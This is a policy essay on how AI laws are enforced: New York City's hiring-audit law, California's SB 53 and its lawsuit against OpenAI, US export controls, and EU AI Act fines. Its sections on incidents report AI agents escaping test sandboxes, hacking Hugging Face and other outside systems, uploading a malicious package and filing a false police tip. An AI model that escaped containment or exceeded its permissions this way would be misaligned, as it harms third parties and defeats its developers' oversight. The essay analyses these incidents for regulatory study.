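In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for the required audits and notices as a job seeker might. *Null Compliance* reports that they covered 391 employers, mostly companies that had hired recent Cornell graduates, and spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its profiles on two job sites. The researchers then checked the students' findings and invited the employers to correct mistakes. The final count was 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only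 11 employers had published both. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice.

The students could not tell whether the roughly 95 percent of employers for which they found no published audit were breaking the law. The study's term for this situation is "null compliance". An employer might not use such a tool, or might use one in a way the law doesn't cover. It might be unaware of the law or still looking for an auditor. It might also have commissioned an audit and kept the results private, or put them where the students didn't look. Missing notices are even harder to interpret, because employers are allowed to send them to applicants by post or email, and the students did not apply for any jobs.

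Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. Another said that it used hiring tools elsewhere but, to comply with the law, did not use them for New York jobs. That employer was complying, but to an outsider it looked the same as one that was ignoring the law. Some employers published statements that they did not rely solely on automated tools, which is not enough for an exemption. One published a bias audit with a long disclaimer that its tool was not covered.

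Nobody can calculate how often the law's penalties are used when employers break it, because the number of breaches is unknown. The European Commission could at least start from published deficit figures when it considered deficit fines, but New York has no register of employers that use hiring tools.

### Why an employer might hide a bad result

The audits that employers published were suspiciously good. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, and perhaps most, fell below that level. Several said that clients had paid for audits of tools covered by the law and then declined to publish the results. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups before the students began their search, though it may also have stopped using the tool. Employers had a good reason to hide bad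 results, but this evidence doesn't prove that they did.

Publishing a poor ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue for discrimination. In 2023, iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a federal case over hiring software that rejected older applicants. Suppose publishing a poor ratio carries a one-in-ten risk of a settlement that size. In the model of honest admission used for Anthropic, the cost of the admission, K, is then $36,500. Even if the damage from being caught concealing the ratio, R, is the maximum annual fine of $547,500, an employer that cares only about money will publish only if the chance of being caught, d, is above about 7 percent.

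### The state auditors' test

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local government, published a review of the agency's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller concluded that enforcement was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The agency relied mainly on complaints and received only two in two years, according to a vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, report that the agency had never checked whether its intake system, including the city's 311 telephone line, was picking up complaints about the law. The auditors checked by calling 311 themselves. DLA Piper reports that 75 percent of their test calls never reached the agency. The vendor's post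 says three of 12 calls got through, which is a small sample. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that an operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law.

The agency had also reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The auditors reviewed the same companies' audits and found at least 17 possible violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the bias auditors, the data and methods, and the way companies had posted the results. Nobody has proved these violations, and one company may account for several. The agency had not followed its own written procedure for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office, which had agreed to help.

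The sample also left out the employers most likely to be in breach. The agency had taken the 32 companies from lists, compiled at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, of employers that had already published an audit. It could therefore find careless audits but not employers that had skipped the audit altogether.

### From violation to fine

An applicant's complaint has to get through several stages before an employer pays anything:

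1. The applicant must realise that the employer used a tool. The notice is supposed to reveal this, so an employer that breaks the notice rule also removes the main warning that it is breaking the law.
2. The applicant must suspect a violation and decide to complain. The agency asks for the name and type of the tool, which a rejected applicant will rarely know, and a successful complaint does not get anyone the job.
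3. The complaint must reach the agency.
4. The agency must establish that the law covers the tool, which depends on how the employer weighed the score, and that the employer broke it.
5. The agency must decide to seek a fine.

The chance of a fine, q, is the product of the chances at each stage. Suppose that at a given employer there is one chance in ten that some applicant notices, and one in five that this person complains. A quarter of complaints reach the agency, as in the auditors' calls. The agency confirms half of the violations reported to it and fines half of those. Then

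q = 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.00125

or one in 800. At those odds even the maximum annual fine has an expected value of about $680, almost certainly less than an audit costs, and q is far below the 7 percent needed to make an employer publish a poor result.

All of these numbers except the quarter are invented, but they show where a reform would help. If the agency fined every violation it confirmed, q would rise only to one in 400. Repairing the telephone line would raise q to one in 200. If the agency inspected one employer in ten each year instead of waiting for complaints, with the same chances of confirming and fining a violation, q would be one in 40.

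### Unable to see, or unwilling to look

In most of the earlier cases, such as the Egyptian coup and the French deficit, the enforcer knew about the breach and chose not to respond. New York's agency usually did not know whether an employer was breaking the law. It also had less to fear from acting, since fining an employer $1,500 a day would not start a diplomatic dispute or bring down a government.

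The agency also had practical excuses. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (Mayuga, 2025), its head at the time told the City Council that the agency had no expertise in artificial intelligence or discrimination and had received no new resources from the administration that enacted the law. She described an "education-first approach" and said the agency had not received a significant number of complaints.

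That would be reassuring only if applicants could recognise and report violations. The agency similarly replied to the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to depend on complaints. Timko and Schmidt report that the agency fully accepted ten of the 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised clearer instructions for complainants, staff training, better tracking of complaints, regular monitoring of the annual audits and more use of the technology office's experts.

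However, the agency declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate fully the possible violations that the auditors had found. Poor detection doesn't easily explain the last refusal, because the auditors had already identified those cases. Some complaints also went unresolved or received an inadequate review. The failure therefore began as one of detection, but the agency prolonged it by choosing not to look for violations, which can let an enforcer avoid the work of punishing them without ever having to refuse.

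The law also did not require the agency to wait for complaints. *Null Compliance* says that the law gave the agency no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller's auditors concluded that the agency could enforce the law proactively. The auditors have the better reading, since nothing in the law's enforcement sections requires a complaint before the agency can act.

### A more aggressive agency

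The agency's attitude has changed since the audit. Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner in early 2026, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani has expanded the agency's budget and staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November warning to the law firm's clients, lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. Levine's AI strategy stresses enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. The city has also ordered a study of how such tools affect employees, under *Local Law 25 of 2026*.

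The agency's most prominent recent success was a wage case. In September 2026 the city recovered a record $131.5 million from the delivery company DoorDash, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Wins Record $131.5 Million From DoorDash for Delivery Workers* (2026). Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division* reports that the agency's new data research division helped win the money. The agency is clearly willing to take on a large company when it has the data. But a wage case is easier to build than a hiring case, because workers know who employs them and what they received, and analysts can compare the payments with what the law requires. A rejected applicant doesn't know whether software scored the application or how much the score counted.

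Levine can get some of that information because the commissioner can issue subpoenas. An employer's account of how it weighs a tool's score would settle the question the Cornell students could not answer. The agency would still have to decide which employers to ask, and those with the most to hide have published nothing that would help the agency identify them.

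## California's frontier AI law and the first actions by US authorities

Since January 2026, California has been able to fine large AI developers that break their own safety frameworks. No such fine is publicly known. When the state sued OpenAI in November 2026, after the company's models broke into another firm's systems, it used older laws on unfair business practices and public nuisances. Federal officials had moved faster in June, when they made Anthropic withdraw two models, but they used export controls, which Congress did not design for AI safety.

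### What SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in September 2025. It is easier to tell who must obey it than it is with New York City's hiring law. A frontier model is one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, and a developer of such models counts as large if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A large developer has these main duties:

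1. It must write, publish and comply with a safety framework covering ten subjects, such as its capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and its response to incidents.
2. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.
3. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and of the other steps it took to follow the framework.
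4. It must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally.
5. It must report a "critical safety incident" to that office within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.
6. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework, though the law excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith.

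The fine depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Every large developer has annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and avoid misleading statements, but the section on fines does not cover them.

Only the state attorney general can sue for the fines. SB 53 gives the attorney general no power to inspect a developer, but it protects employees who work on these risks if they report a violation or a serious danger. Those employees could supply evidence that New York's rejected job applicants did not have.

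### Rewriting the duty

SB 53 makes a developer's voluntary promises enforceable but lets the developer decide what to promise. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" each of the ten subjects, but the law sets no minimum for the safeguards, and no official has to approve a change. A developer that finds a safeguard too expensive can therefore remove it from the framework and explain why. Read literally, the 30-day rule allows a developer to weaken its framework, release a model the next day and publish the justification weeks later.

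This gives the developer a third option besides complying and breaching. Let g again be what it gains by skipping a safeguard, q × s the expected fine, and v the cost of revising the framework, mostly in criticism. The developer keeps the safeguard only if

g < q × s and g < v

Suppose a developer would save $20 million by skipping a safeguard and avoiding a delay. Breaching its framework carries a one-in-two chance of a $1 million fine, while revising the framework would do $2 million of damage to its reputation. The expected fine is $500,000, less than the damage from revising, so the developer breaches. If the legislature raised the fine to $100 million, the expected fine would be $50 million, and the developer would revise its framework instead and still skip the safeguard. A higher fine would make the developer keep the safeguard only if weakening the framework were also expensive or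 slow.

A developer can also leave its firmest promises out of the document it prepares for regulators, as OpenAI did with its halt clause. The ban on misleading statements limits this tactic, because a company that advertises a safeguard it does not use may be liable wherever the claim appears.

Revisions should be allowed because tests go out of date quickly and companies would make fewer commitments if they could never relax them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policies, with companies designing their own safeguards and government bodies checking their claims. The duty to justify changes serves that purpose, because developers have often weakened their frameworks without mentioning it. But this does not justify letting a weaker version take effect before anyone outside the company has read it.

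### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Sam Altman said it was the first to reach the High level for cybersecurity under the *Preparedness Framework*. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released it without safeguards that the framework required at that level. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes these safeguards as protections against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities.

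OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards were required only for models that combined High cybersecurity skills with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. OpenAI also conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report published with the model.

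The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release, and that it could not show the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier and less capable OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks without help. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy. It relied on substitute tests and the judgment of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, had read the documents and found no ambiguity in them.

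The critics have the stronger argument about timing. If a company can decide what an unclear commitment means on the day it would apply, the clarification works much like an amendment that the company doesn't have to justify. It is less clear whether OpenAI broke the law. A court could find OpenAI's reading reasonable, and the good-faith exception would help the company against a charge that it misled the public. But the California Legislature told courts to construe the act liberally to further its purposes.

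The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. No public finding or fine has followed. Officials may have reviewed the complaint and rejected it, or never reviewed it at all, so the case doesn't show either that they refused to enforce the law or that they found no violation.

The dispute also shows companies an advantage of vague drafting, since the attorney general will find it harder to prove a violation if the developer can argue about what its framework meant. Courts often interpret an unclear insurance policy against the insurer that wrote it. SB 53 contains no such rule for frameworks, though one would give developers a reason to write clearly. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, thought the alleged breach especially embarrassing because the law lets a company choose its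 own plan and change it as needed, and requires only that the company not violate the plan or lie about it.

### The Hugging Face break-in

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI announced what it called an "unprecedented cyber incident". It had been testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. The models escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. The state later said the attack involved about 700 AI agents and lasted roughly two and a half days, according to *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026). The models accessed five customer datasets, and Hugging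 Face concluded that they had been looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

This was close to what SB 53's drafters had worried about, since the legislature's findings mention both AI-enabled hacking and loss of control. Yet the state held that the break-in did not meet the law's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported in September. The definition of a critical safety incident explains why. It has four categories:

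- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury. The agents attacked another company's servers, and nobody was hurt.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law reserves that term for dangers on the scale of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury. OpenAI did lose control, but without any injury.
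- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the fourth category might have applied. Its exception for tests may not cover this case, because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking and presumably did not mean to find out whether the agents would escape. But breaking through a technical barrier does not clearly deceive the developer, and the state would also have needed to show an increased risk of catastrophe. The state's reading is defensible, though a bolder official could have argued the opposite.

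A broader definition would have changed less than it seems, because SB 53 does not fine developers for causing an incident. It penalises a developer that fails to report one, misleads the public or departs from its framework, so a company that reported a break-in on time would owe nothing for the break-in. The 15-day reporting period also starts only when the developer discovers the incident, which gives a developer that monitors its models badly more time to report. By its own account, OpenAI learned of this incident from Hugging Face, days after it began.

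State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had sponsored a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would have required reports within 72 hours, including when a model acted by itself in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if no one had yet been hurt. Wiener told Pho that choosing the narrower law had been a mistake. The stricter reporting duty would probably have alerted the state to more of OpenAI's incidents early, but reports alone would not have made the company's test environment more secure.

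### From letters to a lawsuit

Other states reacted first, and they too began their inquiries under general law, without needing a frontier AI law. On August 3, Iowa's attorney general announced that she was leading a coalition of 15 states demanding information from OpenAI, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). The coalition's letter to Altman raised possible violations of "consumer protection and data-privacy statutes" (quoted in City & State PA, 2026). Three weeks later, the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena.

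California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI on September 30 (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on November 16, less than four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two statutes on its cover page. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Section 3494 of the Civil Code, which dates from 1872, lets public officials act against a public nuisance, which is something that interferes with rights the community shares.

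Bonta alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from its experimental models, tested them in a flawed environment and missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. He calls the company's assurances of strict control and constant oversight misleading. He also accuses it of thwarting his investigation by answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, Xinhua reports.

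The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the nuisance. It also wants restitution, any profits from the violations, and a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The two defendants are OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its business.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a problem every major AI laboratory had found. He said that since the attack OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general. He has a point about the rest of the industry. Four days before the state sued, four advocacy groups filed a *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026) against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. The incidents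 they cite include a false tip that an Anthropic model submitted to the Philadelphia police. But similar failures at other companies do not rebut the charge that OpenAI misdescribed its own safeguards, or explain the gap between 27 incidents and 80.

Since 2004, private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law, unlike the state, have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. They also cannot collect civil penalties, and the groups that brought the private suit ask only for court orders.

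### Why the older laws were more useful

SB 53's maximum fine per violation is 400 times the Unfair Competition Law's, but the total under the older law could be much larger, because it depends on how a court counts violations. If the judge counted each of 80 incidents once, the two defendants would together owe at most $400,000. If the judge counted each of 100,000 customers who had read misleading assurances, the maximum would be $500 million. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each violation.

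The available remedies probably mattered more than the money. The only sanction SB 53 gives the attorney general is a fine too small to matter to OpenAI, whereas a judge in an unfair competition or nuisance case can order the company to change how it tests its models. The older laws are also broader, because the state does not have to prove that anyone died, that damage reached $1 billion or that OpenAI departed from a particular sentence in its framework. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a statement is fraudulent if it was likely to deceive the public, even if OpenAI made it in good faith. A company also cannot escape a nuisance claim by revising its own policy.

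SB 53 may still help the state's case. The Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" practices, so a violation of another statute can support a claim under it, and the California Legislature expressly preserved the remedies available under other laws. Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its internal policies, which resembles the breach that SB 53 was written to punish. The disclosure rules also give prosecutors a dated record of what a company claimed in its frameworks and transparency reports, and may do more for enforcement than the fines attached to them.

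Relying on general law also has drawbacks. No California court has yet decided whether testing a dangerous AI model can be a public nuisance, and OpenAI can argue about that for years. A nuisance case by California counties and cities against lead paint makers began in 2000 and ended with a $305 million settlement in 2019. Developers also learn less from a broad standard than from a specific rule, because they find out exactly what the standard prohibits only when a judge rules. One lawsuit is thin evidence about purpose-written penalties in general, but it suggests that the legislature gave the attorney general little reason to use SB 53 alone when it wrote the law with a narrow trigger and a small fine.

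Bonta also had more reason to act than most of the enforcers described so far. The victim had discovered the breach, OpenAI had admitted it, and attorneys general from other states were already investigating. An elected official who sues a large company over a hack that alarmed the public risks little and may gain votes. These conditions may not hold if a developer quietly skips a safeguard and nobody is hacked.

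### New York and Illinois

Two other states have passed similar laws that take effect at the start of 2027. New York's RAISE Act requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation, the same as California's, but rises to $3 million for later ones. New York has also opened a register of large frontier developers, so the state will know which companies to monitor, which New York City did not know under its hiring law.

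The higher fine for repeat violations is still small for companies of this size. The shorter deadline of 72 hours would give officials a chance to respond soon after an incident, but only if the definition of an incident covers what happened. It would not have helped with an event like the Hugging Face break-in if that event fell below the reporting threshold.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, OpenAI interpreted the framework, tested the model and declared itself compliant. An outside auditor with access to the same records could have told officials whether that judgment was reasonable. Audits therefore raise q, the chance of enforcement, without raising the fine.

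The value of these audits will depend on the auditors' independence, which may be lacking in the audits under New York City's hiring law. A developer could also weaken its framework before being audited on whether it follows it.

### Export controls in June 2026

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. Also in June, President Trump issued an executive order describing a "voluntary framework" under which the government could examine leading models for up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this is licensing in practice.

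None of the state laws could have taken a model off the market that quickly. California's attorney general has to persuade a judge before OpenAI must change anything, and the company can keep working in the meantime. An export control order takes effect first, and the company then has to persuade the government to lift it. Congress has also exempted most export control decisions from the usual rules for challenging a federal agency in court, which lowers the agency's cost of acting (C in the earlier model). For Anthropic, withdrawing its best products was a far heavier sanction than a $1 million fine.

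The weakness of this power is that it does not punish a stated breach. A sanction deters bad conduct only to the extent that it is more likely after bad conduct than after good. Let q₁ be the chance of a sanction if the company breaks a safety rule and q₀ the chance if it does not. The company gains from the breach if

g > (q₁ − q₀) × s

Suppose the sanction would cost a developer $1 billion, and officials would impose it on 30 percent of careless developers and 25 percent of careful ones. Carelessness then raises the chance of being sanctioned by only five percentage points, so the threat deters only breaches worth less than $50 million. If officials instead imposed a $200 million sanction on half of careless developers and no careful ones, it would deter breaches worth up to $100 million.

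Secrecy makes this problem worse. In November 2026, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that officials were withholding information about how the framework works. If developers do not know what the government tests for, they cannot easily tell which safeguards would keep their models on sale, and they may conclude that good relations with the administration would protect them better.

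## The EU AI Act's fines for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, and since August 2, 2026, it has allowed the European Commission to fine AI developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover. The fines are for breaching stated duties, unlike the export controls that US officials used against Anthropic in June. By early December the Commission had fined no one, though it was reportedly preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic.

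The duties fall on providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every provider must keep certain documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also address "systemic risks", such as large cyberattacks or AI acting outside human control. These duties applied for a year before the Commission could investigate or fine anyone for breaking them (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026).

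### From a request to a fine

The Commission works through its AI Office and has four main powers, which Christoph (2026) sets out in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*:

1. It can request information, such as technical documentation and safety reports.
2. It can evaluate a model if that information is insufficient, or if the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, warns of a systemic risk. The provider must give access to the model, including its source code if the Commission asks for it.
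3. It can request measures. The mildest is to comply with the Act, and the most severe is to withdraw or recall the model.
4. It can fine a provider that has broken the rules intentionally or negligently, after sending its preliminary findings and hearing the reply.

The Commission can fine a provider that refuses its requests. It can also fine a provider at the first step for sending incomplete or misleading information. Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1 percent for such failures, but the European Commission's *Article 101* sets the same 3 percent ceiling for all violations.

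National ministers do not vote on enforcement, so a company cannot escape a fine the way France and Germany escaped the deficit rules in 2003. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. But the Commission has discretion at every step. It "may" impose fines, and under the European Commission's *Article 93* it may request measures "where necessary and appropriate". Neither power has a deadline, and if the Commission does nothing, the provider carries on as before. The Commission can also close a case by making a provider's own promises binding and declaring no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to competition law, where companies can settle without a finding that they broke the rules.

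The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The law firm Freshfields, in *Understanding fines under the AI Act*, takes turnover to mean that of the whole corporate group. On that reading, a group with a turnover of €20 billion, for example, could be fined up to €600 million. Below a turnover of €500 million, the fixed sum is higher, so a start-up with €100 million in turnover could be fined up to 15 percent of it.

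The EU ceiling is far above California's maximum of $1 million per violation, but the Commission must keep its fines proportionate and may stay far below the ceiling. Suppose the €20 billion company would save €50 million by neglecting the security of its test environments. A fine of €600 million would deter it if the chance of enforcement, q, were above one in twelve. If the company expected a fine of only €60 million, q would have to be above five in six.

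### The first four months

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It asked providers of the most advanced models extra questions about systemic risk. The Italian news agency Radiocor reported in *AI* that about thirty companies received requests and that the questions concerned security, transparency and copyright.

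On September 11 a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time" for providers to get their advanced models under control. He said the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) writes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had never before raised the possibility of a recall over particular incidents.

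Those incidents included OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and several at Anthropic. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Its September 2026 report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, explains that Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but found no attempt to conceal what they did. In October it reported further unintended actions on real websites and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

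OpenAI and Anthropic had both given the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). On December 4, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was "currently assessing the replies" (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

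### Whether the Act covers testing

The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. Barry Scannell, a lawyer at the firm William Fry, argues that the Commission therefore cannot enforce the Act over the break-ins. He calls it "a bit of a stretch" to treat a model that escapes during development as one that its developer has put into service. An unnamed Commission official accepted that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but said it could once a model had escaped and affected the EU market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays both views from Euronews, along with the Commission's comparison to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

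The Commission has also taken a broader position, telling Soares (2026), for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that providers must assess and reduce systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its large pre-training run. On that reading, the breach would be poor risk assessment inside the laboratory, and the escape would be evidence of it.

Scannell's reading fits the Act's structure better. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, describes the Act as "product legislation", built around the moment when a product goes on sale. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that term for planned trials outside the laboratory, and an accidental escape hardly resembles one. The Commission's broader reading fits the Act's purpose better, since a duty to prevent loss of control would achieve little if it began only at release.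 The official's compromise is the least satisfactory as policy because it makes liability depend on whom the escaped model attacks. Two equally careless developers could face different outcomes because only one model's victim had European customers.

OpenAI may have a weaker claim to the exemption than Anthropic. One of the two models that attacked Hugging Face, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale, unlike the other, and an exemption for testing before release might not protect it. The claim depends largely on whether OpenAI was offering Sol in the EU by then. Cornelißen reports that the Commission declined in September to say which model versions were available there.

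The timing of the incidents could also make fines harder to impose. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on July 21 and Anthropic disclosed its first cases on July 30, so the incidents happened after the duties began but before the Commission could fine anyone for breaking them. Both companies will probably raise this. The Commission would have a stronger case over anything that continued into August, such as an inadequate risk assessment left uncorrected, or over an incomplete answer to the October requests.

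The European Commission may not need the AI Act for every case. In January 2026 it used the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, to open an investigation of the social network X over sexualised images made with the Grok chatbot (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). California's attorney general similarly sued OpenAI under older laws. But the Digital Services Act covers online services, and it is unclear whether a model that escapes from a laboratory would count as one.

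### What could keep the fines unused

The AI Office is small. Its unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 people in July, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). That is roughly one person for each company that received questions in August. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, which Christoph cites, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. In July the EU's legislators wrote in the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) that the Commission "should allocate adequate human, financial and technical resources" to the Office. The preamble is not binding, and it makes these resources subject to the ordinary budget process. The same regulation gave the Office more products to supervise.

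A small staff has to rely on what companies disclose, and companies do not disclose everything. Soares reports that the Commission has admitted OpenAI failed to submit a report the Act required about an incident in May, when its models escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public software repository. The Commission's scientific advisers worry that many other incidents go unreported. However, the Office has some independent sources through the confidential channels it opened for whistleblowers and for businesses that build on other companies' models.

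The Commission also has to avoid punishing honesty. It is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic largely because they announced what their models had done. In the earlier model of honest admission, a company that admits what happened now faces K, an investigation and perhaps a fine, while a company that stays silent faces R only if someone finds out. The Act's large fines for misleading answers raise R, but they do little to raise d, the chance of discovery, if the Office never learns which questions to ask. The Commission could lower K by reducing fines for companies that report promptly, which its duty to set proportionate fines seems to allow.

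American trade pressure gives the Commission another reason to avoid enforcement, because the Commission also negotiates the EU's trade agreements. When it fined Google €2.95 billion over advertising technology in September 2025, President Trump threatened a trade investigation the same day. The Commission still fined X, another American company, €120 million under the Digital Services Act three months later. Outsiders cannot tell whether the threat affected the size or timing of that fine. The pressure might also be weaker in a case about escaped AI agents. The US Federal Trade Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic its own demands for documents on October 14, according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny cites, and the American government would find it harder to object to Europeans asking about the same events.

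Legislators can also postpone a duty before anyone has to enforce it. The Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, were due to apply on August 2, 2026. Six days before that, the Digital Omnibus, the amending regulation that also promised the AI Office more resources, took effect and moved the date to December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The preamble cites delays in both technical standards and national enforcement arrangements. Companies could reasonably complain about having to meet requirements without the standards that explain how. But national governments caused some of the delay, and they took part in the decision to postpone, which gave them more time.

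The Omnibus did not change the date for general-purpose models, although industry was pressing for lighter rules. It also added a ban on AI tools for making non-consensual sexual images, which took effect on December 2, 2026. Its postponement of other deadlines therefore shows that legislators will move a deadline when preparations for it are behind. It is weaker evidence that they would shield OpenAI or Anthropic from a fine.

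### Data protection as a forecast

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, also allows large fines on technology companies and has been in force longer. Its maximum fine is higher, at 4 percent of worldwide turnover for the most serious breaches. It took effect in May 2018, and France's regulator fined Google €50 million the following January. The first fine above €100 million came more than three years after the law took effect, when Luxembourg fined Amazon €746 million in July 2021. The largest so far came in May 2023, when Ireland fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' data to the United States.

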